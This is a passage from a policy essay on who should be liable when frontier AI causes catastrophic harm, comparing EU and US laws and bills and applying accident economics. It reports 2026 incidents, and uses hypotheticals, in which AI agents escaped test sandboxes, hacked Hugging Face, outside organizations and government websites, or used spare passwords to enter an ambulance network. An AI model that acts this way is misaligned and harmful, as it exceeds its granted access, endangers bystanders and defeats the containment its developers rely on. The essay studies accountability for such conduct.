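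The list of high-risk systems causes another problem. Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, warned that the distinction between high-risk and low-risk applications could create legal uncertainty. An exhaustive list removes much of that uncertainty for a machine with one purpose. But the list might include agents that dispatch ambulances and omit those that repair backups, and nobody had assigned this agent to dispatch ambulances. If the agent was unlisted, the maintenance company could avoid paying the families anything under the draft by proving that it had chosen, installed, monitored and updated the agent properly.

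The resolution partly addresses this problem by applying strict liability to an unlisted system that has caused repeated incidents with serious harm. That would help the victims of later accidents, but a catastrophe might happen before strict liability applies.

The comparison with a car is also weaker for an agent, because a driver controls the car from moment to moment, while the hospital only specified the result it wanted and left the method to the agent. According to the recitals, as systems become more sophisticated and autonomous, it matters more who defines and influences the algorithms, for example through continuous updates. For a highly autonomous agent, that is largely the developer. The principle that liability should follow control may therefore make the developer liable, at least for harm that the deployer had no practical way to stop.

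A supporter of deployer liability could fairly reply that the maintenance company chose to give the agent passwords and let it work unsupervised overnight. Those choices are a good reason to keep the maintenance company liable, but they do not justify releasing the developer from liability.

### Protecting developers of professional tools

Two American bills would have reduced developers' liability under certain conditions, leaving victims to sue other parties, usually the person or business that used the model. Neither bill designated an operator as the liable party.

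Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the first of them, the RISE Act, in June 2025. Its official title is *To establish immunity from civil liability for certain artificial intelligence developers* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The immunity would cover errors that an AI product makes when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. For example, if a doctor relied on a model that recommended ten times the right dose of a drug, the patient could sue the doctor but usually not the developer.

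To earn this immunity, the developer would have to publish a model card and the model's specification, and keep both current. The model card is a technical description of how the developer trained and tested the product, what it is for and where it fails. The developer could remove trade secrets from the specification only if they had nothing to do with safety, and only with a written justification. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations.

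The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way for the product to fail. If it missed the deadline and the omission caused harm, it would lose its immunity for that harm. The bill also gives no protection for recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

According to the bill's findings, uncertainty about who is liable discourages professionals from using AI, and professionals cannot fulfill their existing duty to understand their tools without information that only the developer has. The bill therefore shifts responsibility for using the product sensibly to a trained person who can check the result, if the developer discloses what it knows about the product's weaknesses.

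This argument is reasonable for doctors and lawyers, who have licenses to lose, often carry malpractice insurance, and usually see the model's answer before acting on it. It is much weaker for an agent that takes hundreds of actions overnight with nobody watching.

Immunity for the developer could also leave an injured patient without compensation, because it does not make the doctor strictly liable. The patient would generally still have to prove that the doctor was careless, and a doctor who had read all the documentation and reasonably trusted the model might win. Since the immunity covers ordinary negligence, the patient would then recover nothing from either of them, even if the developer had been negligent. Strict liability for car owners exists to prevent this kind of outcome.

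The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee. The bill's proposed start date was December 1, 2025, but Congress still had no clear liability framework for AI the following April, when Tech Newsday published *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

### The Illinois shield for critical harms

The state bill in that headline went much further, because it applied to catastrophes. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. It would have protected the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways:

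- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- through conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it, including crimes of negligence.

A developer qualified only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report on release. It could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model's capabilities or risks of critical harm would differ materially from those of a model it had already evaluated in a similar way.

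The thresholds in SB 3444 are close to those in the ARCH Act, but they have the opposite effect. Under the ARCH Act, a developer becomes strictly liable once an accident is bad enough. Under SB 3444, a developer that met the bill's conditions would no longer have been liable for negligence once an accident was bad enough. If an agent's unsupervised and criminally negligent conduct had seriously injured 60 people, they could have sued that developer under ordinary law, but 6,000 injured people could not have.

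The second route to protection is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that liability should follow control. It would have applied only when no human meaningfully intervened, so the developer would have been best protected when the deployer had the least control over what happened. The bill did not make deployers or anyone else strictly liable in exchange. After an accident involving a careful deployer and a merely negligent developer, victims might have had nobody they could sue successfully.

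OpenAI backed the bill. Spokesperson Jamie Radice said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses in Illinois, Tech Newsday reported. In testimony, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework. The bill would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules, and it accepted some European and federal commitments in place of its own requirements.

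These are arguments for uniform safety rules, and a state could adopt them without changing who pays for a disaster. The better argument for a liability shield is that it rewards developers for publishing safety plans. But the reward was out of proportion to what the bill required, and critics focused on this.

As Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected to its requirement of intent or recklessness. The law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, and Lior expected intent to be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for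 very little.

By May, OpenAI had withdrawn its support for the bill's liability shield. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." He said the company had backed the bill as a step toward national standards and had been silent about the shield. That is hard to reconcile with the shield being the bill's main provision, and with the sponsor's description of the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

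The bill never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate returned it to the Assignments Committee on May 22.

Illinois chose a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. Governor JB Pritzker had signed it by July 6, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). It requires large developers to follow a published safety framework and pay for outside audits, so the state got more safety commitments than SB 3444 called for without giving up anyone's right to sue. But it does not settle who should pay for a catastrophe. State officials enforce the law, and it includes no private right of action, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, so victims in Illinois still have to rely on other law.

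## The case for holding several parties liable

Victims would otherwise rely mostly on ordinary tort law, which lets them sue everyone whose carelessness contributed to the harm. Some lawyers and legislators want to keep that rule, even for catastrophes. Their best argument is that nobody can know before an accident whose mistake will cause it.

In the water-treatment case, the developer might have released a model it knew was unreliable with numbers. The fine-tuner might have trained the model on a manual with the wrong units. The assistant's maker removed the dose limit, and the city might have switched off an alarm. Any of these could be the main cause, and several could have contributed. A statute that names one liable party in advance will sometimes name a company that did nothing wrong and excuse the one at fault.

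Choosing a single liable party is even harder when a criminal is involved. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, told senators in September 2026 about an AI model that had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 credential attacks. If such an attack succeeded, the attacker would be most to blame but might never be found. A court would then want to know what the developer had done to prevent misuse and why anyone could reach the controls from outside.

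Supporters also argue that holding more companies liable leads to more care, because each company that might have to pay has a reason to avoid its own mistakes. But this incentive is limited by the company's wealth. Suppose a fine-tuner with $10 million in assets runs a 1% risk of an accident for which its fair share would be $600 million. Its share of the expected harm is $6 million, but it can't lose more than $10 million, so the risk costs it only $100,000 on average. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $1 million on a precaution that would eliminate the risk.

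### What the victims would collect

Adding defendants may or may not add money, depending on who they are. Suppose the water-treatment accident causes $2 billion of harm (the figures in this example are invented). A court assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, which can pay any judgment. It assigns 30% to the fine-tuner, which has $10 million, and 20% to the deployer, here the assistant's maker, which has $50 million. None of them has insurance.

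The residents can collect the full $2 billion from the developer if it alone is liable or if liability is joint and several. Under a third rule, which many American states use in some form, each party owes only its own share. The developer then pays $1 billion, but the fine-tuner pays only $10 million of the $600 million it owes, and the assistant's maker pays only $50 million of its $400 million. The residents get $1.06 billion, leaving $940 million unpaid.

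So when the developer can pay, adding defendants does nothing for the victims and little for the developer. After paying $2 billion under joint liability, the developer could recover at most $60 million from the other two, which would bankrupt them both. It would still bear 97% of the cost, though it was only half at fault.

The results change if the developer cannot be made to pay, perhaps because it has gone bankrupt or is in a country whose courts would not enforce the judgment. They also change if the deployer is rich, so the last column below replaces the assistant's maker with a company that has $5 billion and the same 20% of the fault.

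| Rule | Developer can pay | Developer out of reach | Developer out of reach, rich deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone liable | $2 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Joint and several liability | $2 billion | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Each pays only its own share | $1.06 billion | $60 million | $410 million |

When only two small companies are left to sue, the residents recover 3% of their losses under either rule that allows the suit. Having several defendants mainly protects victims when the developer is missing, and only if another defendant has money. Banks, hospital chains and governments deploy frontier models, so this protection could be worth a lot. But it is hard on the rich deployer, which would pay at least $1.99 billion though it bears only a fifth of the fault.

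Joint liability also doesn't speed up payment. Insurers paid quickly after Three Mile Island because they knew whose policy applied. Four defendants who expect to argue about their shares have good reason to delay paying.

### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Yale Law School professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, is the most thorough recent argument for applying ordinary law to frontier AI. It gives a qualified defense of negligence as the main liability rule for developing and releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that frontier systems run on. Under negligence, a party pays if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Most earlier scholars of AI liability opposed this approach and preferred strict liability or some other regime.

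Ramakrishnan's first reason is flexibility. A foundation model can serve as a chatbot or as an agent with access to a company's servers, and developers release models in many different ways. A "reasonable care" standard can adapt to all of this, but narrower rules may not. Product liability, for example, fits awkwardly when a developer only stores a model or uses it internally. Models can cause harm in this setting too. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, also reported by 葉, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that nobody had bought or deployed for a customer broke out of a test environment and attacked the model-sharing company, trying to steal data.

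Second, negligence takes more account of benefits that the developer doesn't collect. A model that finds flaws in software might earn its developer $500 million, save everyone else $5 billion by helping them fix the flaws, and help criminals do $1 billion of damage that no reasonable precaution would prevent. A strictly liable developer would expect to lose $500 million and might not release the model, even though the public would be far better off with it. Under negligence, a court could count the $5 billion when deciding whether the release was reasonable.

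A supporter of strict liability would answer that the people who suffer the $1 billion of damage should not have to pay for everyone else's benefit. This reply is strong when the harm is large and falls on a few people. Courts would also have to estimate these benefits, and developers would likely give them high figures.

Critics of negligence more often object that victims can't prove it, because the developer holds the records. To address this, Ramakrishnan would borrow the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety that people could legitimately expect, the victim could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The agent that disabled the ambulance service would probably meet this test, since a person who broke into that network would be committing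 a crime. But the jury could still find that the developer had been careful. Ramakrishnan would also have courts allow more claims for economic and emotional injury when a model's behavior resembles serious human wrongdoing.

A negligence standard does not itself determine how many parties can be sued, but it is hard to combine with exclusive liability because the court judges each party by its own conduct. If the developer was careful and the assistant's maker was not, only the maker owes anything. A law that applied negligence and also barred suits against everyone except the developer would then leave the residents with nothing. Nuclear law can protect the valve manufacturer from suits because the operator pays even if it was careful. Anyone who accepts Ramakrishnan's view that a developer should pay only for carelessness therefore has a strong reason to let victims sue the other parties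 too.

Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the dangers of their models, even though society depends heavily on developers to find those dangers. This problem may be worse under negligence than under strict liability, because an internal memo warning of a danger helps to prove that the developer was careless, whereas a strictly liable developer would have to pay with or without the memo. Ramakrishnan thinks no change to the liability rules can adequately solve the problem, and calls for regulation before release, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

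### The EU's list of liable businesses

European law already makes several businesses liable for the same defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces the 1985 directive, which left doubt about whether software was covered. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, but exempts some open-source software. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

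A victim does not have to prove carelessness, but does have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A court can presume either of these if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that it is likely. The victim can then look for a defendant in this order:

1. The manufacturer of the product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective.
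2. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorized representative in the EU are liable as well.
3. If there is no importer or representative in the EU, the company that stores, packs or ships the product for the manufacturer is liable.
4. If the victim can't identify any of these businesses in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. Some online marketplaces are in the same position.

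A company that substantially modifies a product also counts as a manufacturer. When two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable, and the one that pays can seek recourse from the others under national law.

In the water-treatment case, the company that built the assistant would be the manufacturer of the product, and the developer would be the manufacturer of a component, the model. If a defect in the model made the assistant unsafe, the residents could collect full compensation from either company. If the only defect was the missing dose limit, the developer could defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the assistant's design. The city is not on the list because it only used the product, so the residents would need another law to sue it. Even if the city was careless, the manufacturers would owe the residents the same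 amount.

The directive's approach is much closer to joint liability than to channeling, though its list of liable businesses, like channeling, shows victims whom to sue. The list is also meant to ensure that they find somebody inside the EU. Businesses further down the list may not have much money, however. An authorized representative could be a small office with a mailbox, and a model that European customers reach over the internet may have no warehouse or importer. The directive does not require any of these businesses to carry insurance, but it does let governments set up compensation schemes for victims who can't collect because every liable business is insolvent or has disappeared.

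The directive has no cap on damages, which makes it more useful in a disaster than the European Parliament's 2020 draft, which had a €2 million limit. But it covers only harm to individuals, and excludes property they use only for professional purposes. It would cover thousands of poisoned residents, but not the business losses from a week without electricity. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, which could exclude harm from a model that a developer is still testing.

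### The directive the EU withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims bring claims based on fault, including claims that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Victims could have chosen to use these rules against the developer or the user.

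The Commission withdrew the proposed directive in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Parliament took up the argument again on October 22, 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, and compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. The Commission defended its decision, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), published the same day.

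The split does not follow party lines exactly. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute named Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law. Voss belongs to the center-right and led the Parliament's work on the 2020 resolution.

Kokalari's reply is good if the aim is to make developers behave responsibly. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. But fines go to public funds, and a family that lost someone would still need a defendant to sue. The members calling for new rules have not settled who that should be. Reviving the old directive would let victims choose among defendants, while the phone charger comparison suggests that the manufacturer should be liable.

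### The AI LEAD Act's stand-in rule

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill numbered S. 2937, tries to combine one usual defendant with a backup. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2025. It would make the developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product, and strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Like Ramakrishnan's proposal, the bill borrows from the malfunction doctrine: a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, without proof of exactly what went wrong.

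Under the bill, a deployer would be liable in its own right only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. Victims could still sue a careless deployer under state law, unless that conflicted with the bill.

Under Section 302, the court must dismiss a deployer that did neither of these things if the deployer requests it and the developer is a party to the case, is subject to the court's jurisdiction, and can pay any likely judgment. If the developer is missing from the case because the court has no jurisdiction over it, because it is bankrupt, or because victims can't hold it to account for some other reason, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. It may seek an indemnity from the developer, including for its own legal costs.

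If the agent that disabled the ambulance service came from a solvent American developer, the families would sue that developer, and the hospital and the maintenance company could leave the case. If the developer were abroad and beyond the court's reach, either the hospital or the maintenance company might owe the families all the damages, even if both had been careful. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for personal or commercial purposes, so the hospital qualifies by using the agent.

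This is harsh on the hospital, because an indemnity from a developer that has disappeared is worth very little. But the hospital, unlike the ambulance patients, chose its supplier. A hospital that might have to pay in a developer's place has good reason to check beforehand that the developer has money or insurance and that American courts can reach it. Exclusive developer liability would give the hospital no such reason, and in the table above it left the victims with nothing once the developer was out of reach.

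Section 302 has a gap that matters most for catastrophes. Suppose the loss is $2 billion and the developer has $800 million. The developer can't pay the likely judgment, so the hospital can't insist on being dismissed. But the stand-in rule applies only if the developer "is not a party" to the case. Families who sue the developer to get its $800 million may therefore have nobody to stand in for it on the other $1.2 billion. A judge might read the section more generously, since keeping the hospital in the case would otherwise have little point. It would be safer to rewrite the rule so that the deployer covers whatever the developer can't pay.

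The bill's wording on shared fault contradicts itself. If both the developer and the deployer contributed to the harm under the bill's tests, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally makes each party liable for the whole harm, not just its portion. In the worked example, the residents would collect $2 billion under the usual meaning and $1.06 billion if each party paid only its portion, so the phrase could cost them $940 million.

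The sponsors' summary doesn't settle which reading is right. In *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley describe the liability as joint and several but leave out the words about portions. Another part of section 302 limits a deployer's indemnity to the share of the damages that the developer caused. This suggests that a deployer at fault might sometimes have to pay the developer's share as well as its own, which better fits the usual meaning of "joint and several". But the stand-in rule could also lead to that result, so a court would have some support for either reading.

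The bill has separate rules for foreign developers, the defendants that victims are most likely to have trouble reaching. Before offering an AI system in the United States, a foreign developer would have to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers. The agent would have to be a permanent resident and accept the role in writing, and the Attorney General would keep a public register of agents. If a developer did not appoint an agent, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it from deploying its systems in the country.

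This would make it easier to sue a foreign developer, but not much easier to collect the money, since the developer need not keep assets or insurance in the United States. A developer could appoint an agent, lose in court and refuse to pay. The families would again need the hospital to pay instead, and having the developer in the case could make that harder.

The bill also bars developers from using contracts to waive deployers' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a March 2026 discussion draft, has a similar structure. It would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modify or intentionally misuse a product, and it would hold the two jointly and severally liable when both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

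### Makers and users of AI agents that hack

Hawley returned to the subject in September 2026, after AI companies had disclosed several cases of their models hacking outside systems. On September 29 he announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). This is the AI Agent Accountability Act, his bill with Senator Chris Murphy.

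As 葉 describes it, the bill would apply different tests to developers and operators. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it *knew* that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The developer's test is close to ordinary negligence, while the operator's is much harder for a victim to meet. Both could also face criminal charges.

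Under the bill, the developer in the ambulance case would probably have to pay if it had released a capable hacking agent without reasonable limits. The hospital, which only wanted its backup fixed, would almost certainly owe nothing. The maintenance company's liability would depend on what it knew when it gave the agent its passwords. This divides the blame sensibly, but the families would have no one to sue if the developer's safeguards were reasonable and the others suspected nothing.

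At a Senate hearing the next day, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended closing that gap by making both developers and deployers strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). The families would then have someone to sue even if everyone had been careful. However, the hospital would also be strictly liable if it counted as a deployer, and it would need insurance against the conduct of an agent whose workings it could not inspect.

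## Which party can prevent the harm

Making a hospital pay for harm caused by an agent it cannot inspect might still be worthwhile if the hospital could prevent that harm cheaply. If it could not, the threat of a lawsuit would mostly make hospitals more expensive to run. Economists who study accident law therefore look for the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. If that party has to pay for accidents, it will take each precaution that costs less than the damages it expects to avoid.

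People on all sides of the argument about AI liability could accept this test. They disagree about which party it picks out.

### A worked example

Suppose a frontier model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident, so the expected loss is $100 million. For $20 million, the developer can add a safeguard that cuts the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $50 million. The $50 million reduction exceeds the safeguard's cost, so the developer should buy it.

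Suppose 1,000 deployers could achieve the same reduction if each spent $100,000 on its own safeguards. That would cost $100 million to prevent $50 million in harm, so it isn't worth doing. The developer is the least-cost avoider here because it does the work once and every customer benefits.

If the developer is liable, it will add the safeguard. If only the deployers are liable, they might still get it by paying more for a safer model. The safeguard would save each of them an average of $50,000 in expected damages, and the developer could cover its costs by charging each one $20,000 extra. But the deployers would have to know what the safeguard was worth and have enough assets at risk to make it worth buying. Suppose a deployer has only $1 million to lose, and the safeguard reduces its chance of causing the accident by the average amount, five in a million. The safeguard is then worth $5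 to that deployer.

So far the example favors making the developer liable. But suppose one of the 1,000 deployers makes the water-treatment assistant, and only it can have an engineer approve every change in chemical dosing. This would cost $1 million and cut the remaining chance of an accident from 0.5% to 0.4%, which would reduce the expected harm by $10 million. Under exclusive developer liability, the deployer would pay the $1 million and save nothing, because nobody could sue it. It might hire the engineers anyway to protect its reputation, but it would have no legal incentive to.

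The developer would have a reason to intervene, since it would save the $10 million. It could take $2 million off the maker's fee in return for the approval step, which would leave both companies better off, or refuse to supply the model without that step. Either way, the developer would have to know that the precaution exists and check that the engineers read what they approve. A developer with 1,000 customers in different industries will often miss such opportunities.

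The developer could also make its customer promise to repay a fifth of any damages. The customer's share of the $10 million saving would be $2 million, enough to justify the approval step. But its share of the damages from an accident would be $2 billion, and if it has only $50 million, the approval step saves it just $50,000 on average. A discount works better because the money changes hands before any accident, so it doesn't matter that the customer couldn't pay the damages. The ARCH Act would void the promise to repay but apparently not the discount.

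### What economists conclude about developers and deployers

In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) model an accident that two parties could help prevent, where a court can't tell which of them was careless. They assume that both parties can pay.

In one version of the model, care by either party is enough to prevent the harm. Splitting the damages equally then works badly, because each party bears only half the loss and so takes too little care. Making the least-cost avoider pay all the damages works better. If lawmakers can't tell which party that is, they can pick one in advance and let it bargain with the other, as the developer did over the approval step. This is the best economic argument for channeling, but it depends on the bargaining going smoothly.

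In the other version, the harm can be prevented only if both parties take care. A self-driving car, for example, can crash if either its sensors or its software fails. Each company may then neglect its own part because it expects the other to neglect theirs. The paper suggests that courts could avoid this by holding a company fully liable if it can't prove that it took care.

The paper also concludes that when the parties can adjust how careful they are, dividing the damages always produces too little care, however they write their contract. This is too strong, because in the paper's own example of two identical companies, an equal split can produce the right amount of care once the cost of *both* companies' precautions is included, provided each trusts the other. But the conclusion often holds when each party's care helps on its own, because a company that bears half the loss gets only half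 the benefit of preventing it.

One remedy is to charge each party for all the extra harm that a lack of care creates. Suppose carelessness by either party raises the chance of a €1 million accident from 3% to 5%. The extra two percentage points are two fifths of the total risk, so after an accident each party owes €400,000 and the victims receive €800,000. A careless party then expects to pay 5% of €400,000, or €20,000, which equals the expected harm that carelessness adds. But the court has to know both probabilities, and nobody can estimate them that precisely for a frontier model. Exclusive liability also rules out this remedy, since it allows only one party to pay.

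Buiten and colleagues conclude that producers should bear more of the liability as AI systems become more autonomous, because control moves from users to producers. They would still hold operators liable for some harm, since operators decide where to use a system, supervise it, install its updates and profit from it. For rare failures that hurt many people at once, they think strict liability is more practical than negligence because a court doesn't have to work out the ideal level of precaution.

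Trout relies on this research, which supports shifting liability toward developers. But the same economists think that holding producers responsible for *all* harm would put too much of the burden on them, so it is hard to justify exclusive liability with their research.

Their examples include drones, cars and robot vacuum cleaners, though, and they expect AI generally to be safer than whatever it replaces. A rule that slows the spread of such products could therefore lead to more deaths. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) identify a similar tradeoff, in which increasing a manufacturer's share of liability can encourage it to invest more but may also slow the adoption of AI. The risk of slower adoption is a good reason for caution about placing liability on the makers of driverless cars, which replace drivers who already kill people, but a weaker reason when a model could cause a catastrophe and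 the people it replaces may pose no comparable danger.

Kyle Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, narrows the test to the cheapest *deterrable* cost avoider, because there is little point in threatening someone who won't respond. He argues that consumers don't respond reliably to liability, and would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI, regardless of fault. His reasoning also counts against relying on small deployers, like the one above to which a $20 million safeguard was worth $5.

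### Accidents during internal testing

Several AI agents attacked outside organizations in 2026 while their developers were still testing them. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models, including an unreleased one, were responsible (Clyde & Co, *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor*, 2026). In September, OpenAI said its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment, despite security upgrades it had made after the first attack, and it paused training for the second time (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). The company also disclosed that its agents had accessed data from U.S. government websites (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, 2026).

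OpenAI's first disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, and in the most serious case had reached several hundred rows of real data. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. In October, Anthropic revealed that its agents had also meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

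None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but a more capable model could do much more damage in the same way. Choosing a liable party is unusually easy here because the company that trained the model also ran it, gave it its task and decided how to contain it. A rule aimed at deployers would therefore hold the same company liable. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that anyone who deploys a model should answer for its actions as if they were the deployer's own. Under that rule, OpenAI would be liable for the Hugging Face attack as though it had carried out the attack itself.

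Liability may also matter more here than it does for ordinary products. A company that harms its customers can expect to lose business, but Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test. Trout finds that market pressure does less to prevent accidents that harm bystanders, so prevention depends more on liability and insurance.

Under current law, the developer might not have to pay. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* says that victims who sue would probably have to prove negligence, and that they could more easily argue the harm was foreseeable if such incidents become more common. OpenAI would struggle to argue that another escape was unforeseeable, because its agents have already escaped once. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve documents about the Hugging Face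 attack.

English law offers a possible route to strict liability. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, a case from the 1860s, water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbor's mine, and the courts held the mill owner liable without proof of negligence because something dangerous had escaped from his land. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) raises the comparison with AI agents but leaves open several questions, including whether the developer must have been able to foresee the type of harm. A statute could avoid these questions by making developers strictly liable for what their models do during training and testing. It would have to cover models that nobody has sold or released, which product liability law may not cover.

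Anthropic's incidents also involved its testing partner, Irregular. After a misunderstanding between the two firms, the models had internet access during tests that both believed were offline. Anthropic says that measures by either firm could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and that it is fixing the problems "as if the responsibility were ours alone". If a check by either firm would have been enough to prevent the incidents, the economic model supports making one of them fully liable. Anthropic is the natural choice because it can write safety requirements into its testing contracts and refuse to work with a careless partner.

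### Misuse of a hosted model

A hosted model stays on servers that the developer controls or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. Suppose a customer uses one to attack a water plant. Logue looks for a party that liability can deter, which in such cases is usually the developer. A simple version of the test would make only the attacker liable, since the attacker could prevent the harm just by not attacking. That is less helpful, because a criminal who expects never to be caught won't worry about a lawsuit.

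The developer can screen requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what its models did in the tests. This is the company's own assessment, but it suggests developers already have useful precautions for hosted models. A company that resells access may know things the developer doesn't, such as who the customer is. Anat Lior, the Drexel law professor, told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, while companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

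A plant's own security staff might make the same request as the attacker, so a strictly liable developer might refuse both, even if helping the plant would do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan's argument for negligence is most persuasive here, at least for attacks that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped.

The plant can take precautions too, for example by making its controls unreachable from the public internet. If the developer had to compensate the plant in full regardless of its security, the plant would have less reason to take them. A law could reduce a careless plant's compensation but still require the developer to compensate the people the plant supplies in full. Those people can't secure the plant's network, so reducing their compensation would not make anyone safer.

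### An agent with too much access

In the ambulance case, the maintenance company gave an agent passwords and let it work unsupervised overnight. Suppose the agent needed only one of those passwords to repair the hospital's backup, and used another to get into the ambulance service's network. The maintenance company could have withheld the second password with almost no effort. The developer couldn't easily have known which passwords the job required.

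The deployer is the least-cost avoider here, and exclusive developer liability would excuse the company that could have prevented the deaths most easily. Buiten (2024), in *Product liability for defective AI*, reaches a compatible conclusion about product defects, that the legal standard should depend on how much control each side had over the risk and how aware of it each side was. The maintenance company controlled the passwords, and it knew, or could easily have checked, what they opened.

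The developer can still take some useful precautions. It could give the agent narrow permissions by default, make it ask before entering another organization's network, and warn customers what might happen if the agent didn't ask. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that some victims will argue that an agent's vendor failed to warn deployers about foreseeable risks. It also predicts that courts will consider whether businesses took reasonable care in choosing the vendor.

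Producers can also use warnings to avoid responsibility. Buiten and colleagues expect that if producers were liable for all harm from fully autonomous systems, they would stop marketing them as fully autonomous and fill the manuals with instructions to supervise them. Customers ignore long lists of warnings. Buiten and colleagues suggest an "autonomy label", similar to Europe's energy labels, which would show buyers how much supervision a system needs and help courts divide responsibility after harm occurs.

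Much of the appeal of AI agents is that nobody has to watch them, so a developer that advertises an agent for unattended overnight work should not escape liability because it recommends constant supervision on page 40 of the manual. But if the developer states on the label that a person must approve access to outside networks, and the maintenance company turns approval off, there is a strong case for letting victims or the developer recover money from that company.

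### Agents from several companies

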